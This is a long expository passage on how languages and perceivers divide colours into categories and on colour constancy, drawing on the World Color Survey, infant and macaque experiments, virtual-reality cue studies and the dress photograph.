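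### Telling shades apart and grouping them

The wavelengths in a rainbow change smoothly from one edge to the other, but most people see bands. Some of the banding comes from the eye, and even a person with no colour words would see it. Light between 650 and 700 nanometres excites the L and M cones in nearly constant proportions, so that whole range looks much the same red. Around 580 nanometres the proportions change quickly, so a shift of 10 nanometres makes yellow look greenish or orange.

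The rest of the banding comes from how people group colours. Anyone with normal vision can see that lime green and bottle green are different, but English speakers call both green. *NICE*, a paper on modelling colour names by computer, estimates that people can distinguish nearly 2 million colours and recall about 30 colour categories. Newton counted seven colours in the spectrum partly for the arbitrary reason that a musical scale has seven notes.

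The boundaries between colours do not simply follow from the ability to tell shades apart. If they did, we would expect them to lie where the eye is most sensitive to small changes. *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories* (Davidoff and Fagot, 2010) cites measurements in which sensitivity within the greens peaks at 525 nanometres. This is in the middle of the category, since green meets blue at about 495 nanometres and yellow at about 550.

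Davidoff and Fagot also give a philosophical argument that perception alone cannot produce colour categories. Nobody can distinguish light of 630 nanometres from light of 629.9, so if one is red, the other must be too. The same goes for 629.9 and 629.8, and enough of these steps would make blue light red. They conclude that something other than perception, such as colour words, must set the boundaries between colours.

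But the same puzzle arises for anything that changes gradually. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, yet we don't need the word "bald" to see that one man is bald and another isn't. A perceiver could sort shades without words by matching each one to whichever of a few typical examples it most resembles. The borders would be blurred, but light of 630 nanometres would still be grouped with tomatoes and light of 470 nanometres with the sky. We therefore need experiments to find out whether colour categories depend on words.

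### What the world's languages share

In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay challenged the popular view that languages vary at random in how they divide up colours. They showed speakers of 20 languages 329 coloured chips and asked which chips each basic colour word covered, and which were its best examples. They concluded that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same 11 categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. In a language with only two basic colour words, one covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. Later words split these groups, and blue usually gets its own word after red and yellow.

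Kay and Cook, in *World Color Survey*, list the objections to Berlin and Kay's study. The study often used only one speaker per language, all the speakers also knew English, and the interviews took place around San Francisco. The linguistic anthropologist John Lucy added that the investigators decided which colour each foreign word counted as, so the universal categories might exist only in their minds.

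The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response to such doubts. Fieldworkers visited an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, and looked for people who spoke no other language. They showed each person 330 colour chips, one at a time in scrambled order, and asked for the name of each colour. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades from white to black. Each speaker then pointed to the best example of every colour word.

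Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, used these answers for a test that did not depend on anyone's impression of the data. They found the average position in colour space of the chips that each word covered. Then, for each word $c$ in a language $l$, they found the nearest word $c^*$ in each other language $l^*$ and added up all the distances:

$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*} \; \sum_{c \in l} \; \min_{c^* \in l^*} \text{distance}(c, c^*)$$

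$D$ is small if words from different languages cluster in the same places. To find out how small $D$ would be by chance, Kay and Regier had a computer rotate each language's words around the hue circle by a random amount, which keeps the spacing of the words within each language but destroys any agreement between languages. They did this 1,000 times, and $D$ was larger than in the real survey every time.

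Words also bunch around the basic English colours. Kay and Regier located the 11 basic English colour words on the array and counted the survey speakers' words whose average position fell on each chip. The count averaged about 153 per chip at the English locations and 61 elsewhere.

The languages still differ a lot. Most of those in the survey have a single word for green and blue, and almost none has a word for pink or orange. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has a boundary where English has none. Kay and Cook report that, on later analysis, Berinmo fits the general pattern but a few other languages do not. Even speakers of one language often disagree. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues found in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016) that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many chips unnamed and agreed about few of the others. The categories found in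 other languages appeared only when the researchers looked at how words were distributed across the whole community.

The scrambled surveys rule out the idea that each people places its colour words uninfluenced by anything it shares with other peoples. They do not show what that shared influence is. It could be the human eye, the colours of the things around us, or the reasons people have for mentioning colour.

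### Few words or fine distinctions

Dividing colours into categories in a language is rather like choosing shirt sizes. Nothing in customers' heights marks where medium ends and large begins, and a shirt maker could offer any number of sizes. But one size would fit hardly anybody, fifty would be expensive to stock, and a single size for both very short and very tall customers would be useless.

In 2007 Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal applied a similar idea to colour. They proposed that good categories group similar shades together and keep dissimilar shades apart. Some ways of dividing colour space do this better than others because the space is irregularly shaped. The most vivid yellows are light, for example, and the most vivid blues are dark. The best divisions a computer could find resembled those of real languages, at least for vocabularies of up to six colour words. *Does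 optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* reports that the results are unsatisfactory for eleven, the number of basic colour words in English.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, took into account the disadvantage of having more words. Suppose a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. Let $M$ be the speaker's idea of the colour, $W$ the word and $U$ the colour itself. Because nobody sees or remembers a shade with perfect precision, $M$ is a probability distribution over similar shades.

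The complexity of a vocabulary is the amount of information that its words carry about speakers' ideas. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\, q(w|m) \log_2 \frac{q(w|m)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is how often speakers need to express the idea $m$, $q(w|m)$ is the chance that they use the word $w$ for it, and $q(w)$ is how often they use $w$ overall. A language with one word for every colour has a complexity of zero. The accuracy of a vocabulary, $I(W;U)$, is the amount of information that its words carry about the colours themselves. An efficient vocabulary is one that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

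$$F = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The number $\beta$, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy counts relative to simplicity.

Suppose, for example, that there are only four colours, scarlet, crimson, cobalt and ultramarine, and that people need to mention each equally often. Someone who has seen scarlet thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it was scarlet and a 25 per cent chance that it was crimson, and someone who has seen crimson thinks the reverse. People confuse the two blues just as easily, but nobody confuses a red with a blue.

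| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | $F$ when $\beta$ = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| One word for scarlet and cobalt, one for crimson and ultramarine | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 |

Before the speaker talks, the listener has four equally likely colours to choose from, or two bits of uncertainty. A word for the reds leaves two equally likely colours, or one bit, so it supplies one bit of information. A word for scarlet and cobalt leaves 1.81 bits, because all four colours are still possible. A vocabulary with this word is just as complex as one with a word for the reds, but it gives the listener less than a fifth as much information. Using four words adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy to the two-word vocabulary that groups the reds together, because the speaker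 often can't tell scarlet from crimson. Four words would beat those two only if $\beta$ were above about 5.3.

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the same formula to the survey languages and to English, using distances in colour space to work out how easily people confuse two chips. They compared each language with 39 altered versions, made by rotating its colour words around the hue circle. For 93 per cent of the languages, the real vocabulary balanced accuracy and simplicity better than any altered version. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were all close to 1.03, so accuracy seems to count for only slightly more than simplicity.

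In this model, small increases in $\beta$ make new categories split off from old ones, in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay described. Agarabi, a language of Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, a language of Ivory Coast, both correspond to values of $\beta$ just above the one where blue splits off. Dyimini speakers have a clear category for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less about theirs. However, the model wrongly predicts that yellow emerges before black, white and red, which are the main colours that the simplest vocabularies in the survey distinguish.

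An efficient vocabulary also has blurred boundaries. People become gradually less likely to use a word as a shade becomes less like the word's typical meaning, so they should disagree most about shades near a boundary. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to name 18 shades in Kazakh, Russian or English. About 94 per cent of the names given to a light, vivid yellow were words for yellow, compared with 20 per cent for a darker shade of the same hue, which also received names such as mustard and brown.

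Zaslavsky and colleagues used colour vocabularies to estimate how often people need each colour, which looks circular. To guard against this, they tested each language with estimates from other languages. When they instead assumed that people need all colours equally often, real vocabularies still came close to the best possible balance but resembled the predicted vocabularies less.

A more serious problem is that efficiency is too easy to achieve. Computer-generated vocabularies made from random rounded patches of colour space often come closer to the theoretical limit than real languages do, so efficiency alone can't make a vocabulary look human. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, suggest that the missing part is how vocabularies develop. They had neural networks learn colour words from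 one another and use them to communicate, and the resulting vocabularies were both efficient and similar to human ones. Kay and Cook describe another simulation, in which artificial speakers began with only the human ability to tell hues apart and developed vocabularies much like those in the survey.

### Colours worth talking about

Edward Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, found that in all 110 survey languages, colour names help a listener identify red or yellow chips more precisely than blue or green ones. They also analysed photographs and found that the objects people pick out tend to have warm colours, while backgrounds tend to have cool ones. People talk more about fruit, animals and other people than about stretches of sky or foliage, so they have more use for precise words for warm colours.

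Gibson and colleagues tested the idea on the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane' colour words conveyed less information than those of Spanish or English speakers, and the Tsimane' were less likely to mention colour when describing familiar objects. This makes sense if their familiar objects seldom differ only in colour. Colour words help people distinguish a green cup from an otherwise identical blue one, but they aren't needed to ask for a banana. According to *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals*, Tsimane' speakers tend to use one term for all of green and blue.

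People's ability to see more warm shades may not fully explain why warm colour words are more precise. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colours and emotions, reports that all known languages have more basic words for warm colours than for cool ones, and that the categories green and blue cover half of colour space. It also reports that people can detect smaller physical differences between warm samples than between cool ones, which could explain why languages have more warm words. But the colour space that Zaslavsky and colleagues used already allows, at least roughly, for how well people tell shades apart, and their model still fitted better when some colours were in greater demand than others.

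Colin Twomey and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from the colour words of 130 languages. Assuming that vocabularies are efficient, they calculated how often people must need to refer to each colour. The need was 30 times as high for some colours as for others, and highest for the colours of conspicuous objects, including the ripe fruits that primates eat. The calculation used no information about fruit, so this match is independent evidence that need shapes vocabularies.

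Colours can also be useful to creatures that have no words for them. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes a computer model that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. The researchers trained only its last layer to sort colours, using a few narrow bands of hue as examples. When they shifted the bands, the borders between the model's colour groups, about seven around the hue circle, mostly stayed in the same places. These borders largely matched those of ten human observers. A model trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from artificial ones did not develop human-like borders.

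This suggests that categories can be a by-product of learning to recognise things. But people chose the photographs and the thousand kinds of object the model had to recognise, so human interests shaped its training. The model therefore doesn't show what categories an animal with other interests would form.

### Babies and monkeys

Babies can see colours before they can name them. Alice Skelton and colleagues (2017) tested 179 babies aged four to six months. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which uses some of the same data, describes the method. Each baby saw one hue eight times and then a new one. Babies prefer to look at something new, so a baby who looks longer at the new hue has noticed the difference. The study used 13 pairs of hues and showed each pair to a separate group of babies.

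The babies treated some pairs of colours as different and others as the same, which let the researchers work out the babies' categories. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the babies had at least five: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These categories were related to the retina's cone-opponent signals.

The way babies group colours is good evidence that people don't need colour words to do so, but weaker evidence that the groups are innate. Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* notes that all the babies came from one culture. By four months they had also spent a long time around coloured toys and clothes. A baby's categories don't determine an adult's either, since these babies separated green from blue and most of the survey languages don't.

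Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, found a similar boundary by measuring blood oxygen in the brains of babies aged five to seven months. Activity towards the back and sides of the brain increased when a colour alternated between green and blue, but not when it alternated between two greens. The researchers chose pairs that were equally far apart in a standard colour space. If distances in that space don't match how different shades look, the green and the blue may have been easier to tell apart than the two greens. Recent work with monkeys shows how much such a mismatch can matter.

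Macaques have almost the same cones as humans and similar early visual processing, but no language. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, trained four of them to remember colours. A monkey saw a coloured disc for three quarters of a second, then a blank screen, then four discs, one of which was an exact match. It got a drink if it looked at the match. The discs came in 64 hues from around the hue circle, and the monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

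The monkeys' mistakes could reveal their colour categories, because a monkey with a category centred on teal should tend to remember nearby hues as more teal than they were. At first the results seemed to show two categories that all four animals shared, one centred on teal and the other on peach. People doing similar tasks show about four categories, roughly pink, orange, green and blue.

The spacing of the hues could also have explained teal and peach. The 64 hues were evenly spaced in a standard colour space, but equal steps in that space might not look equally different. If the hues around teal look more alike than the rest, a monkey that makes ordinary small errors will pick teal hues too often, just because it has more of them to confuse.

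Garside and colleagues separated the two explanations, categories and uneven spacing, by comparing mistakes in both directions. If teal is a category, a monkey should mistake a bluish teal for pure teal more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing should make the two mistakes equally common. They fitted a model of each kind to the data, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and scored both on a scale where lower is better. The uneven-spacing model scored 197,402 and the category model 198,616, so the monkeys had no categories in common. When the researchers reanalysed data from people, the category model did better, scoring 76,191 against 76,912.

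One monkey did have a category of its own, centred on pea green. So macaques can form colour categories without language, and the method can detect them. Garside and colleagues think language may be what makes people's categories agree.

That goes beyond what the experiment shows, since monkeys differ from people in many ways besides lacking language. The hues were also all equally light and equally saturated, so they included no good red or yellow. If macaques share a category for the red of ripe fruit, this experiment could have missed it. But it does show that similar eyes and early visual processing are not enough to make animals put the boundaries among these hues in the same places.

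Monkeys might come to agree on colour categories if the same colours mattered to all of them. *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement* (Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes two monkeys that spent nine years learning about twelve coloured shapes, in six hues at two levels of brightness. On a colour-matching task unrelated to the shapes, each animal then showed between four and six biases, while untrained monkeys showed two. This fits the idea that use creates categories. But the two monkeys' biases were not in exactly the same places, and the researchers' attempt to separate true categories from uneven spacing was inconclusive.

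Evidence from brain damage is also mixed. Davidoff and Fagot cite patients who had lost the meanings of colour words and could no longer sort colours into groups, although their colour vision was still normal. But *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* cites a more recent patient, RDS, who could still categorise colours despite having trouble naming them. This one case shows that an adult can keep colour categories without ready access to their names, but it does not show that the categories could have developed without names.

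### Whether names change what people see

Russian has one basic word for light blue, *goluboy*, and another for dark blue, *siniy*, but none that covers both. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares and asked which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers answered faster when the wrong square was on the other side of the border between *goluboy* and *siniy* than when all three had the same name. English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared while they rehearsed a string of digits, but not while they remembered a visual pattern.

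Davidoff and Fagot describe similar results from speakers of Berinmo and of Himba, a language of northern Namibia. In memory tests, each group was better at telling colours apart when its own language gave them different names. Neither group did any better at the English border between green and blue. Davidoff and Fagot infer that learning colour words makes shades on either side of a border look more different.

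Much of the other evidence for this stretching has not held up. Researchers often tested the border between blue and green, which lies where one of the cone-opponent signals changes sign and the eye is especially sensitive. A blue and a green may therefore be easier to tell apart than two greens for reasons unrelated to their names. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, point out that the advantage often disappears when experimenters choose pairs of shades that are equally easy to tell apart.

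Unequal sensitivity can't fully explain the results for Russian, because the English speakers saw the same blues with the same kind of eyes. But the Russian speakers' advantage may come from the names rather than from seeing the blues differently. If two squares look slightly different and also have different names, a person has two reasons to answer "different". Rehearsing digits stops people from using the names, so they have to judge by appearance alone. On this explanation, names speed up decisions and help memory, but the squares look the same to both groups.

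It is still unclear when names help most. *Categorical perception as inference under uncertainty* examines the idea that language has an effect mainly when shades are hard to tell apart. If someone only roughly remembers a shade, remembering that it was *goluboy* helps narrow it down. But *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that the effect of categories grows with the difference between shades, and finds no effect at the border between purple and pink. These results are hard to reconcile unless people use names differently in memory tests and in direct comparisons of colours.

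### Borders that move

Aizenman and colleagues asked whether colour borders stay fixed even for a single person. Twenty people played a virtual-reality game with a blue sabre in one hand and a green one in the other. As cubes with coloured stripes flew towards them, they had to strike each cube with the sabre that better matched its stripe. The border was the hue at which a player used the two sabres equally often. Neighbouring hues were equally easy to tell apart, so uneven sensitivity could not create a border.

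In some rounds, the researchers shifted the whole range of hues towards blue or towards green. On average, the border between blue and green moved about half as far as the range did. A fixed border would not have moved, and a border that depended only on the range would have moved just as far as the range. The border between pink and purple also moved part of the way. The effect remained when the researchers balanced the numbers of blue and green cubes, and when the sabres kept the same colours throughout.

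A border's resistance to moving does not necessarily show that it marks a real category. In a final experiment, ten people sorted only greens, where English has no border, and their dividing line also moved only part of the way. Aizenman and colleagues suggest that players combine what they see with an expectation based on recent colours, and that a remembered pure green may act as an anchor.

The experiment shows that people can sort colours quickly without relying on the boundaries between their colour words, and that an experimenter's choice of colours can partly create the border that the experiment then finds. It does not show that the meaning of "blue" changes during a 16-minute round, because the players were matching colours, at nearly one cube a second, rather than naming them. Someone whose dividing line has shifted might still call the same stripes blue when asked.

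### Missing from the light but not arbitrary

The eye determines which shades people can tell apart and which ones look alike. This does not require language. Garside's monkeys, which had no shared categories, still mostly confused each hue with its neighbours, so they seem to order hues around the circle much as we do. This ordering makes some groupings very unlikely. As far as anyone knows, no language has a basic word that covers yellow and blue but nothing in between.

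The colours of things in the world also constrain colour categories. Gibson's explanation implies that if fruit and animals were mostly blue and the sky and leaves were red, languages would have many precise words for blues and only a few for reds. The number of colour words in a language depends partly on how much use people have for them. Speakers of a language mostly agree on the categories, and this agreement probably depends on their talking to one another.

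Some details of colour vocabularies may be arbitrary. It is hard to think of a reason why English speakers should change from "green" to "blue" at 495 nanometres and not at 492, or why Russian should have two basic words for blue when English has one. But not every division would be equally good, since rotating the colour words of most languages around the hue circle gives a worse vocabulary.

Colour words can be informative even when their boundaries are invented. In the example with four colours, a word for the reds removed half of the listener's uncertainty, while a word for scarlet and cobalt removed less than a tenth. Neither boundary is in the light, but the one around the reds follows similarities that people can see. A speaker who uses one word for green and blue is not wrong to apply it to the sky. An English speaker who calls the sky blue tells the listener more, but English needs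 an extra word to make that distinction.

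## Colour constancy and what vision recovers when the light changes

A page that looks white outdoors still looks white under a household bulb, although it reflects yellower light there than in daylight. Vision scientists call this colour constancy. Without it, colour words would be of little use. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, cite measurements suggesting that without constancy, 40 to 50 per cent of the chips in the World Color Survey would move into a different colour category under a different light.

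How well constancy works also affects whether a yellowish look is good evidence of a yellowish page.

### Why one patch is not enough

At each wavelength, the light that a surface sends to the eye is the illuminant multiplied by the reflectance, and the eye receives only the product. Paper that reflects 80 per cent of 50 units of light and paper that reflects 20 per cent of 200 units both send 40 units. The same thing happens with colour. Take any illuminant $E$ and reflectance $\rho$, multiply the illuminant by some function $f$ and divide the reflectance by it:

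$$E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda) = \big[E(\lambda)\,f(\lambda)\big]\left[\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{f(\lambda)}\right]$$

The light a surface reflects is the product of its reflectance and the light falling on it, so a white wall in bluish light can send the eye the same light as a bluish wall in white light. Someone looking at one patch through a tube could not tell the two walls apart.

A whole scene contains more information than a single surface, because the same light usually falls on many surfaces. For example, a white card might reflect 90 per cent of the light at every wavelength and a grey card 30 per cent. In units where completely reflected white light excites each cone type by 100, a completely reflected yellowish light might excite the L, M and S cones by 100, 90 and 40.

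| Card | Light | L | M | S | Divided by the white card's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Grey | White | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| White | Yellowish | 90 | 81 | 36 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Grey | Yellowish | 30 | 27 | 12 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Dull yellow | White | 30 | 27 | 12 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.13 |

The grey card in yellowish light and the dull yellow card in white light excite the cones identically. Dividing each cone type's response to a card by its response to the white card in the same light distinguishes the two cards, and gives the grey card the same three numbers in both lights. This is von Kries scaling, after the physiologist Johannes von Kries, who proposed that each cone type adjusts its own sensitivity to the prevailing light.

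For grey surfaces the method is exact. If a surface reflects the same fraction $r$ of the light at every wavelength, and the white card reflects the fraction $w$, then both fractions come outside the integrals and the rest cancels:

$$\frac{K_L\int L(\lambda)\,E(\lambda)\,r\,d\lambda}{K_L\int L(\lambda)\,E(\lambda)\,w\,d\lambda}=\frac{r}{w}$$

The result no longer depends on the illuminant. For a coloured surface, however, $\rho(\lambda)$ varies with wavelength and has to stay inside the integral, so the scaling is only approximate.

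Scaling can fail for metamers. Surfaces A and B, the two yellows that match under one lamp but not under a redder one, both excite the L cones by 0.307 under the first lamp. Under the redder lamp, A still excites them by 0.307, but B excites them by 0.445. By Smith and Pokorny's sensitivities, a perfectly white card's L response rises from 1.344 to 1.508, so scaling multiplies the new responses by 0.89. That gives 0.274 for A and 0.396 for B, when both should be 0.307. No method could avoid the problem entirely, because anyone to whom A and B look the same under one lamp and different under the other must see at least one of them change colour.

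Such pairs mean that constancy cannot hold for every surface under every light, and some scientists have argued from them that constancy is impossible. How much they matter in practice depends on how often they occur. Gegenfurtner and colleagues compared 17 coloured chips with 11,302 measured reflectances under five lights. On average, a chip had about six metamers in the collection, and eight of the chips had none.

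### Finding a substitute for the white card

Nothing in a scene marks which surfaces are white, so the visual system needs other cues to what the light is like. Four cues have received the most attention.

One cue is the local surround. The grey card's responses are a third of its white neighbour's in both lights, and ratios between neighbouring surfaces generally change much less than the responses themselves. Another cue is the brightest patch, which a visual system could treat as white. This works in most rooms but fails if the brightest thing in view is a yellow door. A third is the scene average, which a visual system could treat as grey, so that a yellowish average means a yellowish light. This fails in a forest, where grass and leaves make the average greenish in any light. The last is a familiar object, such as a hand, whose usual colour the viewer knows.

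To find out how much each one contributes, experimenters usually score constancy with the constancy index. It is 0 if a surface's apparent colour changes as much as the light reaching the eye, and 1, or 100 per cent, if the apparent colour does not change at all.

Suppose someone sees a chip in daylight and must then find the same chip in greenish light. A person with perfect constancy would choose the chip with the same reflectance, while a person with no constancy would choose the chip that now sends the eye the same light as the original did in daylight. If these two chips are 24 units apart in colour space, and the person picks one 18 units along the line from the no-constancy chip to the perfect match, the constancy index is 18/24, or 0.75.

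Real choices rarely fall exactly on that line, and versions of the index differ in how they score the misses. Suppose a person's choice is 5 units to one side of the perfect chip. One version subtracts the whole error as a share of the distance, which gives 1 − 5/24, or 0.79. The other, called the Brunswik ratio, counts only progress along the line and gives 1. Since people's memory for colour is imprecise, the first version gives a score below 1 even to someone who has allowed for the light perfectly. Gegenfurtner and colleagues simulated such people and got an average of about 80 per cent, roughly the ceiling many earlier studies had found. The Brunswik ratio has the opposite fault, because a choice far to one side can still score 1.

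### Removing the cues one at a time

In a real room, one cue is hard to remove without disturbing the others. Gil Rodríguez, Hedjar and colleagues (2024), in *Color constancy mechanisms in virtual reality environments*, did it with headsets that showed ten people an office and ten others a forest. Each person memorised a grey lizard in neutral light. After a minute in one of five lights (neutral, blue, yellow, red or green), they looked for the lizard among five candidates. In coloured light, one candidate had the original's reflectance, one sent the eye the same light as the original had in neutral light, two fell between these, and one lay beyond the reflectance match.

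With every cue present, constancy was high. The researchers then disabled the cues in turn. They put the lizards on a leaf that sent the same pink light to the eye under every illuminant, so the local surround was no help. They added a bright object that stayed neutral in every light, which made the brightest patch misleading. They neutralised the scene average either by adding floating balls in colours opposite to the light's or by changing the reflectances of existing objects.

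The table gives the resulting changes in the index, in percentage points, that Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) calculated in *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*. It also includes results for a neural network that they tested on the same task.

| What the researchers changed | People, office | People, forest | Network, office | Network, forest |
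|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surround | −24 | −14 | −17 | −16 |
| Brightest patch | −8 | −1 | 0 | −11 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −21 | −11 | −37 | −64 |
| Scene average, by changing reflectances | −75 | −67 | −87 | −78 |

People relied little on the brightest patch, which many cameras use to correct the colours of photographs. That may be partly because the added object took up only a small part of the scene and people were often looking elsewhere.

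The two ways of neutralising the average had very different effects. Gil Rodríguez and colleagues fairly conclude that people divide the scene into objects and interpret it, rather than simply averaging the light from every point. But a better visual system would not have avoided the near-total loss of constancy in the last row. If everything in a forest under greenish light has its reflectance altered to cancel the green, the light reaching the eye is much like that from an ordinary forest in neutral light, which is the same problem as with the two walls.

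Heidari-Gorji and colleagues trained the network on computer-generated images to work out the reflectance of each point. They then adjusted it on images of the office and the forest with all the cues in place, but never trained it on the altered scenes. Across the conditions, its scores correlated with people's average scores at 0.79 in the office, 0.68 in the forest and 0.55 for the two combined. Six other methods, which all first estimate the colour of the light and then correct for it, reached at most 0.46 overall.

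The researchers suggest that people, like the network, may not need to estimate the light. This would explain why people are poor at saying what colour the light is but good at recognising surfaces under it. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the network was trained on these scenes and the other methods were not. The floating balls also affected the network more than people, lowering its score outdoors by 64 points and theirs by 11.

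In a second experiment, 16 people looked for lizards on leaves of four colours. Keeping the light from the leaf constant lowered their constancy mainly when the illuminant's colour was opposite to the leaf's. On a purple leaf in the office, they lost about 26 points in yellow light and none in blue. Averaged over the four leaves in the office, the network lost 3 points when the colours were similar and 4 when they were opposite. *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, which compared networks with nine people on simpler rendered scenes, finds that the networks achieve lightness constancy differently from people.

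### From laboratory screens to an office

In 1986 Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves introduced a test in which people adjusted a flat coloured patch on a screen under one simulated light to match a patch under another. Under some conditions the constancy index, on which 100 per cent means full compensation for the change of light, was only about 20 per cent. Later studies with more realistic scenes found higher values. *Colour Calibration of a Head Mounted Display for Colour Vision Research* describes a rise from about 30 per cent with flat patches to about 90 per cent with realistic scenes.

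For a test closer to everyday life, Gegenfurtner and colleagues asked 16 people to bring in an object whose colour they knew well, such as a green scarf, a red candle or a pink toy hippo. The experimenters kept the objects out of sight until the study was over. Each person then came to an ordinary office lit by daylight from a window and chose from 1,600 coloured chips the one that best matched their memory of the object. They repeated this over several weeks, while the experimenters covered the window with greenish, yellowish, reddish or violet filters. Before choosing, each person spent at least two minutes sorting boxes of chips by hue, which gave their eyes time to adjust.

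The participants chose the same chip in filtered light as in daylight about half the time, and the same chip or an immediate neighbour 90 per cent of the time. The average Brunswik ratio was 93.9 per cent and the median was 99.2. On average, a choice was about 5.5 units from the perfect one, and people's memory for these objects was accurate to within about 5 units. So most of the remaining error may have come from memory rather than from the change in light.

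Several differences account for the gap between these results and the early ones. On a screen with two simulated lights, the eyes never fully adjust to either, and the local surround is almost the only cue. Constancy is also low when people are asked to make two patches look the same, and higher when they are asked to make them look as if cut from the same paper. The response method matters too. Gil Rodriguez, in *Colour Constancy in Virtual Reality Under Dual Illumination*, compared three methods in scenes with two lights. Choosing among objects gave the highest constancy index, and adjusting one patch to match another gave a poor one, partly because participants found an exact match hard to make.

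The office experiment also favoured a finding of strong constancy in some ways. The filters were fairly pale, participants had just had an unusually good look at how the light affected colours while sorting 1,600 chips in every hue, and the scoring used the more lenient index. But the raw choices are impressive without any index, and people spend most of their lives in rooms more like that office than like a screen of flat patches.

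The experiment also gave slight evidence that people's visual systems have adapted to natural light. Daylight varies between yellowish and bluish, and people's choices agreed better across two filters when the filters differed in roughly this way than when one was greener and the other more purple.

### The dress

In February 2015 a badly lit photograph of a striped lace dress spread across the internet because people could not agree whether it was white and gold or blue and black. The dress itself was blue and black.

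The usual explanation starts from the problem of the two walls. The lighter stripes in the photograph are a pale blue. They could be white cloth in bluish shade or blue cloth in yellowish light, and the photograph has few clues to decide between them. Bayesian accounts of colour treat seeing a surface as working out the most probable cause of the cone responses. Write $s$ for the surface, $e$ for the illuminant and $c$ for the cone responses. If surfaces and lights vary independently, Bayes' rule gives

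$$P(s, e \mid c) \;\propto\; P(c \mid s, e)\; P(s)\; P(e)$$

The first term on the right measures how well a surface and a light together explain the responses. The other two measure how common that surface and that light are, according to what the visual system has learned.

Suppose that white cloth in bluish light and blue cloth in yellowish light explain the photograph equally well, and that white and blue dresses are equally common. If a viewer's visual system gives bluish light a probability of 70 per cent and yellowish light 30 per cent, the probability that the cloth is white will also be 70 per cent. For a viewer with the opposite expectations, the probability of white will be 30 per cent. Now suppose the photograph also contains a clue, such as a person standing in the same light, that is nine times as probable if the light is yellowish. The probability of white falls to about 21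 per cent for the first viewer and 5 per cent for the second, so both should see blue. On this account, people see the same colours in ordinary scenes because good clues outweigh their different expectations.

*Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* (Aston, Denisova and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who see the dress in the photograph as white and gold tend to think the light is bluer and dimmer, while people who see it as blue and black think the light is yellower and brighter. The paper also describes demonstrations with the real dress. Under a single white light, 86 per cent of 847 people called it blue and black and 2 per cent white and gold. Under a blue light and a yellow light together, 46 per cent called it blue and black, 12 per cent white and gold, and 42 per cent something else. In another demonstration, adding a person to the scene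 shifted responses towards blue and black, which fits the idea that people use the familiar colour of skin as a clue to the light.

Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested the account by removing information about the light. They cut the photograph into squares, shuffled them, and asked 48 people to rate how blue the result looked. The two groups' ratings of the original photograph differed by 43 points on a scale of 100. The difference shrank as the squares got smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they were 5 pixels wide or less. Hesslinger and Carbon point out that shuffling also makes the dress unrecognisable, so the loss of its shape and fabric could explain the smaller difference.

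The link between how people see the dress and how they see the light is also weaker evidence than it seems that expectations about light cause the difference. Anyone who sees the cloth as white has to explain the blue somehow, and the light is the obvious explanation. The judgement about the light could therefore be a result of seeing the cloth as white, not its cause. A proper test needs to measure a person's expectations about light without using the dress.

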